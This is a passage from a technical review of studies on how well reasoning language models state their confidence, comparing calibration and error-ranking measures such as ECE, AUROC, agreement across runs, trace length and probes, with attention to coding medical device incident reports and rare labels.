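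Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better than the instruct model on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. The three exceptions they discuss concern AUROC. There is a fourth exception in ECE, because R1-Distill-Qwen scores 0.105 on MMLU-Pro mathematics, which is worse than Qwen2.5's 0.094. The 36 combinations are not independent, because three of the six reasoning models are compared with the same instruct model.

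The improvement in ranking is less secure than the improvement in calibration. The figures above come from runs in which the model always picked its most probable token. When R1-Distill-Qwen ran with its recommended random sampling, its AUROC was 0.767 on TriviaQA and 0.716 on NonambigQA, slightly below Qwen2.5's scores in the table. Its ECE was still much better than Qwen2.5's, at 0.070 and 0.194.

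According to Yoon and colleagues, the three AUROC exceptions arose because the instruct models tended to give 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they picked the nearest option and gave 85%. The researchers call this an unearned advantage, but it would still help a user find wrong answers. Incident coding could provide a similar cue, since a description that matches no label on the list probably needs a person's attention.

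### Alternatives and second thoughts

Qwen3-32B can run with thinking on or off, so the two modes can be compared within one model. In a version of the test that asked only for a phrase, thinking lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778, while accuracy rose by only 2.5 points. The reasoning trace itself therefore seems to improve stated confidence, apart from any effect of training.

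Yoon and colleagues edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces to find out which part of the trace matters, then had the model answer again from the edited text. In one condition, they cut the passage where the model assesses its confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, it removed every alternative and change of direction, leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

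| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

None of the three edits changed accuracy by more than about a point. Removing the alternatives hurt calibration the most, leaving the model about as overconfident as it was with no trace. This fits the account of implicit answer conditioning that Welch and colleagues give for token probabilities. An answer looks certain when the trace contains arguments only for it, but if the trace also discusses two alternatives, the model can take that written doubt into account when it states a confidence.

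However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of removing alternatives from the effect of removing hedges. In Yoon and colleagues' published example, the straightened trace has also lost its hedges, and removing hedges alone accounts for more than half of the rise in ECE on TriviaQA. They also report no control in which GPT-4.1 cut a similar amount of other text.

Removing the hedges from the reasoning traces made calibration worse but ranking better. On TriviaQA, the model's stated confidence was then almost always 95% or 65%, and its answers were generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%. An office with a sample of checked answers could set a threshold between the two values and separate right answers from wrong ones better than with the original, hedged traces.

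Further testing supports the view that the content of the trace matters. The researchers cut traces off after each tenth of their length and asked the models for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' stated confidence generally became more accurate as the trace went on. The instruct models showed no steady improvement, and on NonambigQA they were best calibrated before they had written anything. Token probabilities behave differently. In Welch and colleagues' test, they rose along the trace at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers.

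In the other test, the researchers gave instruct models three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces as examples to imitate. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The two other instruct models also improved. But the baseline prompt contained no examples, so some of the gain may come from including any worked examples at all. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) concludes, much as Yoon and colleagues do, that a model's self-reported confidence should be trusted only after the model has explicitly explored the possible answers.

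### Still overconfident on hard questions

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025, and no instruct models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The questions ranged from school science (ARC-Challenge), where every model was more than 90% accurate, to obscure facts (SimpleQA), where every model scored below 40%. The models' high confidence was justified on the easy sets, so calibration looked good there, but their confidence stayed high on the hard sets even as accuracy fell.

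The researchers measured how well each model's stated confidence followed question difficulty by correlating its accuracy with its expected calibration error (ECE) across five question sets. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on every question. If its accuracy on three sets is 90%, 80% and 40%, its ECE is 0.05, 0.15 and 0.55. ECE rises by as much as accuracy falls, so the correlation is −1. Gemini's correlation was −1, and those of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 were close to −1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was −0.69, so its confidence followed difficulty somewhat better. These correlations are rough because they are based on only five question sets.

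Yoon and colleagues' own results on hard questions look much the same. These are the figures for the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA:

| Pair | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 33.3 → 40.1 | 0.431 → 0.245 | 0.522 → 0.537 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 40.2 → 40.2 | 0.460 → 0.327 | 0.516 → 0.572 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 23.8 → 30.9 | 0.494 → 0.396 | 0.567 → 0.542 |

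All three reasoning models are better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts, even though GLM-Z1 is no more accurate than its counterpart. But an ECE between 0.25 and 0.40 is very poor, and an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.57 is barely better than guessing. None of the six models would give an office much help in picking out wrong answers to questions this hard.

These models are all from 2024 and 2025. Newer models still seem to differ from one another. In the 2026 results on *AstroAlertBench*, thinking made Claude Opus 4.7 uniformly confident but left GPT-5.4 with a useful spread of confidence ratings.

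### A phrase or a number?

Mei and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Yoon and colleagues mainly had models choose from ten phrases with probability ranges, but they also tried phrases alone and had models write a probability such as 0.95. The table gives their results on NonambigQA, again with the instruct model first. For Qwen3, the two figures are for thinking off and on.

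| Pair | ECE, phrase | ECE, number | AUROC, phrase | AUROC, number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.259 → 0.219 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.705 → 0.736 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.222 → 0.143 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.672 → 0.719 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.295 → 0.302 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.729 → 0.768 | 0.647 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.370 → 0.246 | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.600 → 0.710 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

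When the models write their confidence as a number, three of the four reasoning models lose their advantage in ECE. This partly explains why Mei and colleagues found such large errors. If Yoon and colleagues had used only that format and reported only ECE, they might have concluded that reasoning doesn't improve stated confidence on these questions.

Every reasoning model, however, has a higher AUROC than its sibling in both formats, and each ranks its answers better when it states confidence as a number rather than a phrase. Yoon and colleagues consider plain numbers inadequate for estimating confidence because calibration suffers. But numbers are the better choice for selective prediction with a labelled sample, where ranking matters more than calibration.

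### Better confidence or just better accuracy?

When a model becomes more accurate, its ECE can fall even if its stated confidence stays the same. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that help separate the effect of higher accuracy from that of changes in stated confidence. It compares instruct models, distilled models that imitate a stronger model's reasoning traces, and models trained to reason with reinforcement learning. At 32 billion parameters, these are Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B, whose developers applied reinforcement learning to the distilled model. Each cell gives the three models' results in that order.

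| Test | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.7 / 65.7 / 51.3 | 0.752 / 0.240 / 0.183 | 0.695 / 0.813 / 0.928 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 39.4 / 62.6 / 63.6 | 0.411 / 0.217 / 0.174 | 0.603 / 0.798 / 0.790 |
| SuperGPQA (many subjects) | 31.2 / 48.1 / 50.4 | 0.446 / 0.352 / 0.298 | 0.644 / 0.659 / 0.665 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5.3 / 7.3 / 6.8 | 0.623 / 0.702 / 0.624 | 0.615 / 0.611 / 0.615 |
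| FreshQA (facts, some of them recent) | 35.2 / 36.3 / 36.2 | 0.438 / 0.483 / 0.442 | 0.732 / 0.769 / 0.789 |

ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, because overconfidence in one bin and underconfidence in another both add to it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \bigl|\,\text{average confidence} - \text{average accuracy}\,\bigr|$$

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On GPQA, that sum is about 80% for the instruct model, 84% for the distilled one and 81% for Skywork. Average confidence hardly changed while accuracy rose by more than 20 points, so most of the fall in ECE came from better answers.

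Confidence did change in other cases. On AIME, Skywork was less accurate than the distilled model but better calibrated, because its average confidence was about 70% rather than 90%. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than the instruct model DeepSeek-V3 (68.7% versus 48.5%) but less confident on average (about 77% versus 84%). This second comparison is imperfect because R1 is not a further-trained version of V3.

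AUROC doesn't depend directly on the error rate, so it is a better guide to whether a model's confidence has become more informative. It improved a great deal on AIME and GPQA but barely changed on SuperGPQA and SimpleQA. Reasoning seems to help a model judge its answer when it can check that answer by working through the problem, but much less when the answer depends on a fact the model may not know.

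The gain from reinforcement learning on AIME is surprising, because *CALIBER* found that rewarding only correct answers made stated confidence on mathematics almost uninformative. The starting model may explain part of the difference, since Skywork began from one that already wrote long traces full of alternatives and corrections.

Zeng and colleagues also worry that distillation makes errors harder to spot, but on AIME, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model's confidence picked out wrong answers further above chance than the instruct model's did. They cite a fall in AUPRC-N, which measures how well low confidence picks out wrong answers, from 0.959 for the instruct model to 0.753 for the distilled one. A random ordering would get a score equal to the error rate, which was 0.903 for the instruct model and 0.343 for the distilled one.

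### Does more reasoning raise confidence?

According to Mei and colleagues' abstract, reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning", but the paper's detailed results are milder. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More effort improved both accuracy and calibration on average across the question sets. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, neither changed much. Calibration got clearly worse only on SimpleQA, where accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

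The strongest evidence for growing overconfidence comes from questions that a model answered wrongly at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. From low to high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, which shows that more reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. Confidence on right answers may have risen by as much or more, so these figures don't establish that confidence became less informative. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether it did.

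A model can gain confidence on each question when it reasons for longer and still be less confident on questions that need a long trace. This may be why Zeng and colleagues seem to contradict Mei and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues found that longer traces went with lower stated confidence, especially in DeepSeek-R1, but they compared different questions at a single setting, and hard questions tend to produce both long traces and low confidence. Mei and colleagues had models put more effort into the same questions.

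Yoon and colleagues lengthened traces by adding "Wait," to the end to force more reasoning, but this didn't consistently improve calibration either.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues that calibration gets worse once a model reasons beyond a certain point. Its theory assumes that a model settles on an answer at the start and then generates support for it, so its confidence grows while its accuracy stays the same. The paper acknowledges that real models can change their answers partway through.

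The experiment provides almost no support for the theory. It used 47 trick questions, and only 574 of 1,368 responses were usable. The only model that answered at several levels of reasoning was Llama-3.1-8B, a small instruct model prompted to reason more or less. Some of the reported numbers are also impossible. At the highest level, average confidence was about 98% and accuracy was 73.9%, a gap of 0.245, yet the reported ECE is 0.015, and ECE can't be smaller than that gap.

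The confidence gap was largest without reasoning, at 0.493, and smallest at the highest reasoning level. If anything, more reasoning reduced overconfidence in this model.

### Asking a model to find its own mistakes

If considering alternatives improves stated confidence, reviewing the finished trace might improve it further. Mei and colleagues gave the question, trace and answer to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They tried a neutral prompt, a prompt to identify flaws in the trace, and a version of the second prompt with the original confidence hidden.

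In one example, o3-mini was asked what year Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. It guessed 1961 from the artists' biographies and reported 75% confidence. The correct answer is 1969. When the model reviewed the reasoning trace, it found that the trace relied on guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

A chemistry question from GPQA went less well. All three models in this test had answered it wrongly.

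| Model | First confidence | Neutral review | Told to find flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 95 | 95 | 75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Claude's reviews praised the chemistry of the first answer and raised its confidence. DeepSeek R1 listed several possible flaws and dismissed them all.

The neutral prompt made calibration slightly worse on average across the hard question sets. The prompts that asked for flaws generally improved it, most of all on SimpleQA. The gains came from o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled.

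A model told to find flaws may lower its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. This would improve ECE on SimpleQA, where most answers are wrong, without helping to separate the wrong answers from the right ones. Mei and colleagues' results are consistent with such a general shift, because the prompt that hid the original confidence slightly worsened ECE on StrategyQA, where the models were more often right. Testing whether the review finds actual mistakes would again require AUROC. CrowdStrike's experience with security alerts is discouraging, since an untrained judge gave nearly every alert the same confidence.

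Zeng and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which the model answers, then rates its confidence in a second turn of the same conversation. The table compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of this method with the ECE of asking for the answer and confidence together.

| Model | AIME, together → second turn | SimpleQA, together → second turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.752 → 0.289 | 0.623 → 0.506 |
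| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.240 → 0.193 | 0.702 → 0.725 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (instruct) | 0.570 → 0.502 | 0.515 → 0.500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.136 → 0.167 | 0.324 → 0.551 |

Asking for confidence in a second turn removes most of the distilled model's advantage over Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AIME. On SimpleQA, it makes DeepSeek-R1 worse calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, though R1 was much better when it gave its answer and confidence together. The comparison between reasoning and instruct models can therefore depend on when the prompt asks for confidence, so a buyer should test a model with the prompt the office will use. Del and colleagues get a better ranking by combining stated confidence with agreement over two or more runs.

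### Answering when it would be better to decline

When a model can't answer a question, the most useful thing it can say is "I don't know". Zeng and colleagues report how many factual questions three groups of models left unanswered across SimpleQA and FreshQA combined. Tu and colleagues give the same counts for one of those groups, the 32-billion-parameter models.

| Group | Instruct | Distilled | Reinforcement learning |
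| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 (V3) | Not tested | 81 (R1) |

Zeng and colleagues then looked at the questions that the instruct model declined but the reasoning model answered. The distilled 32B model answered 3.7% of these correctly, compared with 17.5% of the questions that both kinds of model attempted. The instruct model was therefore right to decline these questions, since a closely related model nearly always got them wrong.

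The distilled model answered about 2,400 questions that its sibling model had declined, getting roughly 90 right and 2,300 wrong. Answering them was better than declining only if the benefit of one right answer outweighs the harm of 26 wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 did better, with 11.4% right, but its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones by almost eight to one.

An answer that should have been a refusal does less harm if it is given with low confidence. If we assume the models are overconfident at every confidence level, we can estimate their average confidence as before, by adding ECE to accuracy.

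| Model | Questions both models attempted: accuracy, confidence | Questions the instruct model declined: accuracy, confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.5%, about 82% | 3.7%, about 75% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 17.1%, about 77% | 3.2%, about 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6%, about 66% | 11.4%, about 49% |

All three models were less confident on the questions that their instruct counterparts had declined, so their stated confidence still reflects some of the doubt behind the refusals. Before rounding, the drop is only about six points for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and nine for Skywork, and a reader would probably not take a stated confidence of 75% as a warning. DeepSeek-R1's confidence drops by about 18 points, to 49%. That is still far too high, but the drop is large enough that a confidence threshold could be somewhat useful.

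Declining to answer also affects the calibration scores. Zeng and colleagues compute them only on attempted questions, so a model that declines the hardest questions is scored on an easier set. On all attempted SimpleQA questions, the distilled 32B model's ECE was 0.079 higher than the instruct model's. On the SimpleQA and FreshQA questions that both models attempted, the difference was 0.049. Some of the apparent harm to calibration from reasoning training therefore comes from answering more questions.

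The counts may exaggerate how much reasoning weakens a model's uncertainty estimates. The prompt called for the model's "best guess" with a confidence score, so a model that answered every question was following its instructions. The distilled models were also built on base models rather than the instruct versions, so they may never have had the general training that taught the instruct models to decline.

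The pattern also has exceptions. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests on factual questions, in which the reasoning model o1 left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

In incident coding, a model can decline by leaving a code off the list or by reporting that no code fits. MADE's prompt instructs models to assign a label only if they are sure. A reasoning model that rarely leaves a question unanswered might also rarely leave out a doubtful rare code. This could lead it to propose more labels without identifying them more accurately. A direct test would add reports that match none of the definitions and count how often each version of Qwen3 assigns a code anyway.

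## What repeated runs and other signals can recover

Repeated runs can show whether different traces end in different answers, which a single trace can't. The share of runs that give an answer estimates its probability averaged over all the traces the model might write.

### When every run makes the same mistake

Agreement is a useful signal only if wrong answers vary between runs. If every trace wrongly attributes the soot on the infusion pump to overheating, all the runs will agree on the wrong code.

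In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues ran each question 15 times and picked out the cases in which every run gave the same wrong answer. Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites their results for semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of the answers varies between runs. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on errors that did not.

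Althoubi also tested whether reasoning makes a model's errors more alike. The study ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, eight times on each of 1,171 mathematics and multiple-choice problems, with thinking switched on and off. If n of the runs on a problem are wrong, and nₐ of those give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong runs match is:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

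If four runs are wrong, three with the answer "overheating" and one with "fire", C is 6/12, or 0.5. Thinking raised the average C in all ten comparisons (two models, five test sets). For the 8B model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Thinking also made the models more accurate, so the problems they still got wrong may have been unusually difficult. But C also rose on the problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them.

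As a result, agreement became a somewhat weaker signal. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options, thinking lowered its AUROC from 0.852 to 0.723 for the 8B model and from 0.868 to 0.771 for the 32B model. On GPQA, the AUROC hardly changed. But thinking also improved accuracy, cutting the share of problems on which most runs were wrong from 37% to 14%.

### Two runs and two signals

Del and colleagues measured how much each extra run adds. They tested three 2025 reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects, and six in the humanities. They generated ten runs per question and repeatedly drew K of them at random to estimate what K runs would achieve.

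Let S be agreement across the K runs, M the set of runs that gave the most common answer, and cᵢ the confidence stated in run i. The study compares S with the average stated confidence V and with the mean of the two, H:

$$V = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} c_i, \qquad H = \frac{S + V}{2}$$

If two runs both answer "arcing", with confidences of 0.95 and 0.85, S is 1, V is 0.90 and H is 0.95. If the second run answers "short circuit" instead, S falls to 0.5. A random choice breaks the tie, so V is 0.95 or 0.85, and H is correspondingly about 0.73 or 0.68.

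The table gives average AUROC over the three models and the tasks in each field.

| Signal | Runs | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

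Two runs with both signals beat eight runs with either signal alone in all three fields and on 14 of the 17 individual tasks. The exceptions are law, GPQA and the AIME competition problems.

Combining agreement and stated confidence probably works because each signal breaks the other's ties. With two runs, agreement can only sort questions into those with matching answers and those without. Stated confidence also takes few values, but it can order the questions within each group. This would also explain why Del and colleagues got nearly the same AUROC with almost any mix of the two. Averaging scores with and without reasoning helped safety classifiers in much the same way.

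The gain over a single stated confidence is 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in each of the other fields. Del and colleagues suggest that mathematics benefits more because RLVR concentrates on it. But AIME makes up a third of the mathematics average and has only 60 problems. In a typical run, gpt-oss-20b got two or three of them wrong, too few for a reliable AUROC. Without AIME, the gain in mathematics is 0.079, not far above the gain in the other fields.

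A second run seems more useful when the model answers the question again than when it reviews its first answer. Del and colleagues tried three prompts that had the model read its finished trace and rate the answer. The best prompt reached an AUROC of 0.738 in mathematics, well below the 0.842 from combining two runs.

Adding signals doesn't always help, though. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) combined three signals on 99 trivia questions. Compared with stated confidence alone, the combination raised AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 for a DeepSeek model but lowered it from 0.937 to 0.926 for Claude Sonnet. DeepSeek made only nine errors, so these differences may be noise. Althoubi fitted a weighted combination of six signals on one mathematics set, and it did no better than agreement alone on the four other sets. None of the six was a confidence number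 stated by the model, which may be the signal that helped Del and colleagues.

### Why the study of pictures favours agreement

Del and colleagues advise against relying on agreement alone, while Welch and colleagues recommend it for reasoning models that work with pictures. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Welch and colleagues | Del and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
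| Runs for agreement | 10 | 2 to 8 |
| Tasks | Four picture datasets | 17 text tasks |
| Main ranking measures | PRR, Spearman's ρ | AUROC |
| Alternative to agreement | One yes-or-no self-check | Stated number, averaged over runs |

The number of runs explains part of the conflict. Welch and colleagues compared agreement across ten runs with a single self-check. The nearest comparison in Del and colleagues' data is between agreement across eight runs and a single stated confidence, and agreement also does better there in all three fields. Stated confidence does better when both methods use the same number of runs.

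The different measures can be put on one scale. Welch and colleagues report AUGRC, which reflects both the error rate e and the ranking, so AUROC can be calculated from it:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUGRC} - e^2/2}{e(1-e)}$$

These are the approximate results for the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Dataset | Agreement, ten runs | Self-check, one run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MathVista | 0.88 | 0.62 |
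| OK-VQA | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Agreement averages about 0.73 in the picture study, close to the 0.71 to 0.79 that Del and colleagues found with eight runs in the text study. The alternative to agreement was weaker on pictures, where the self-check averages only 0.62, than on text, where one stated number scored 0.69 to 0.74. Welch and colleagues did not ask for a number, so we don't know whether combining one with agreement would help on pictures too.

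The studies' results also differ on whether reasoning makes agreement more informative. Reasoning helped on all three of Welch and colleagues' question-answering datasets, but Althoubi found a slight loss overall. Del and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's agreement was weaker at high reasoning effort than at low effort for the same number of tokens.

One reason may be that "no reasoning" means different things in the two studies. Welch and colleagues' models answered directly in one to four tokens. Althoubi's models wrote more than 1,100 tokens on average even with thinking off, so they were still working through the problem. Some reasoning might make agreement between runs more informative, while a lot of it might make their errors more alike. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on the picture questions agreement had a slightly higher PRR for the thinking model than for the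 instruct model prompted to reason, even though the thinking model's traces were much longer. The poor result on pet breeds also remains unexplained.

### Trace length as a cheap signal

A model tends to write more when a question is hard, so a long trace may be a warning sign. Counting its tokens requires only one run and no access to probabilities. Providers that charge by the token often report the count even when they hide the trace, so an office could probably use this signal with GPT-5.

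Devic, Peale and colleagues proposed trace length as an uncertainty signal in *Trace length is a simple uncertainty signal in reasoning models* (2025). According to Althoubi, trace length had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.79 in their reasoning models and between 0.56 and 0.60 in base models, on ten sets of knowledge and multiple-choice questions. They concluded that training a model to reason changes the relationship between length and correctness.

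Althoubi's results support length as a signal but not that conclusion. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in reasoning models and 0.878 in the others. The type of question mattered more than the type of model. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on open mathematics problems and from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions, where lengths vary less. In all eight models, AUROC was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four test sets combined than on MATH-500.

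*U-Space* (October 2026) found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four test sets. The lengths of right and wrong traces still overlapped a great deal, so length is a weak guide to whether any single answer is right.

Some of this success may come from runs that hit the token limit. These runs are long by definition and count as wrong if they end without an answer. In Althoubi's tests, 8–11% of the reasoning models' runs on AIME reached the limit, compared with under 1% on MATH-500.

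Other signals can also reflect trace length. Counting phrases such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's traces gave an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) sets up a similar check for token confidence, sampling 16 traces per problem and measuring how well confidence separates right from wrong traces after controlling for length.

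A trace may be long just because the incident report describes three separate problems. An office would need to compare traces for reports of similar length with similar numbers of codes. Even then, trace length gives one score for the whole report and can't show which code is doubtful.

### Reading the trace and the model's activations

A single run contains useful information beyond its answer tokens. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measures the model's token uncertainty throughout the trace. Uncertainty falls along both right and wrong traces, but the average levels for the two groups differ in some parts of the trace. The study finds that the shape of the whole curve strongly predicts correctness in mathematics and logic. Unlike answer-token confidence, the curve includes uncertainty from before the answer is settled.

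An activation probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to predict whether an answer is correct. Researchers train the probe on activations from answers already marked right or wrong. It adds almost no computation to a run, but it requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT-5.

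In Althoubi's six-signal combination, a probe on the last token received the second-largest weight, after agreement, in all eight models, so it seems to carry information that agreement lacks. But its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.21 in six of the models when Althoubi moved from MATH-500 to the other test sets, and rose in the other two. The AUROC that Althoubi gives for the probe alone was close to chance, at 0.466, or 0.510 after removing the effect of length. An office would probably have to train a probe on its own coded reports and check it again whenever the reports change.

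*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) trains an estimator that scores a trace as the model writes it. In the paper's examples, the score usually rises along correct traces and stays low on wrong ones, while scores based on token confidence overlap much more between the two groups. Both this estimator and CrowdStrike's trained judge for security alerts learned from marked answers, but few offices have hundreds of thousands of them, especially for rare events.

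### Counting votes for each label

All of these methods assume one answer per question, but a MADE report has about nine codes. A simple way to measure agreement on each one is to count how often it appears. If run i produces the set of codes Lᵢ, the vote for code c over K runs is:

$$v_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[c \in L_i]$$

Suppose a reasoning model codes the pump report five times. Each run produces nine codes, eight of which are always the same. The ninth is "electrical arcing" in three runs and "short circuit" in two. Both are rare and belong to the broader code "electrical problem".

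| Code | Frequency in past reports | Runs that list it | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unexpected shutdown | Common | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Electrical problem | Common | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Electrical arcing | Rare | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Short circuit | Rare | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |

The office could accept the eight unanimous codes and ask a person only to choose between arcing and short circuit. The votes also include short circuit, which a single run that returned arcing would have left out.

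For their instruct models, Agarwal and colleagues used a graph-based score that compares whole lists. It is a sum over the eigenvalues of a matrix of Jaccard similarities, and because such matrices have no negative eigenvalues, it simplifies to:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{1}{d_i}, \qquad d_i = \sum_{j=1}^{5} W_{ij}$$

Here Wᵢⱼ is the Jaccard similarity of lists i and j, so dᵢ is the total similarity of list i to all five lists, including itself. In the pump example, an arcing list and a short-circuit list share eight of ten codes, so their similarity is 0.8. This makes dᵢ equal to 3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6 for each arcing list and 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4 for each short-circuit list. U is 3/4.6 + 2/4.4, or about 1.11, close to the score of 1 for five identical lists.

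The score would be the same if the runs all agreed on arcing but split three to two over two common codes. The score also depends on the length of the lists. If each list had only two codes, one fixed and the other split three to two, U would be about 1.48. The graph-based score can help an office choose which reports to refer, as it did with the instruct models. But it doesn't show the reviewer which code to check, and a long list of settled codes can hide doubt about a rare one.

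Votes are a coarse measure, since five runs allow only six values. If 80% of a model's traces end in arcing, all five runs will still list arcing about a third of the time, so a unanimous vote is not proof of certainty. A rare code that never comes up in the model's traces also gets no votes, however often the office runs the model.

An office could also apply Del and colleagues' method to each code by averaging its vote with the mean confidence stated in the runs that list it. If those three runs gave arcing 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, its combined score would be (0.60 + 0.85)/2, or about 0.73. It is unclear whether this would help. Agarwal and colleagues found stated confidence useless for ranking, but they tested it only on instruct models.

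### What the extra runs cost

Token use grows in proportion to the number of runs, and reasoning models already use many tokens per run. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-32B wrote about five times as many tokens per problem with thinking on as with thinking off. The table multiplies the average tokens per problem in each mode by the number of runs.

| Qwen3-32B | Runs | Tokens per question, all five test sets | Tokens per question, MMLU-Pro |
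| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking off | 1 | 1,135 | 723 |
| Thinking on | 1 | 5,581 | 3,186 |
| Thinking on | 2 | about 11,200 | about 6,400 |
| Thinking on | 5 | about 27,900 | about 15,900 |
| Thinking on | 8 | about 44,600 | about 25,500 |

Classification can take much less compute. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B wrote about 130 tokens per pet picture, so ten runs came to about 1,300 tokens. But MADE's prompts are long, because each includes ten past reports that can take about 2,300 tokens apiece. The prompt is the same in every run, so software that can store the processed prompt needs to read it only once. Welch and colleagues point out that the runs are also independent, so a system with enough capacity can do them at the same time.

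Agarwal and colleagues consider the extra runs not worthwhile for instruct models, because they added so little to token entropy. The case for repeated runs is stronger with reasoning models, whose token scores rank errors so poorly. An office could reduce the number of runs by running every report twice and adding three more runs only when the two lists differ. If they differed for a quarter of reports, the average would be 2.75 runs instead of five. If both runs made the same mistake, the report would still go through unchecked.

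## Why confidence on rare labels is hard to measure and correct

Before an office relies on a confidence signal, it has to check the signal against reports whose correct codes it knows. It will have thousands of these for a common label but perhaps only five for a rare one. With so few cases, a model that fails completely can still get an excellent score on the usual measures.

### A label the model never predicts

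Suppose 10 of 10,000 reports describe a battery fire, and a model gives the label "battery fire" a confidence of 0 every time. All the predictions fall into the lowest bin, where average confidence is 0 and the share of fires is 0.001:

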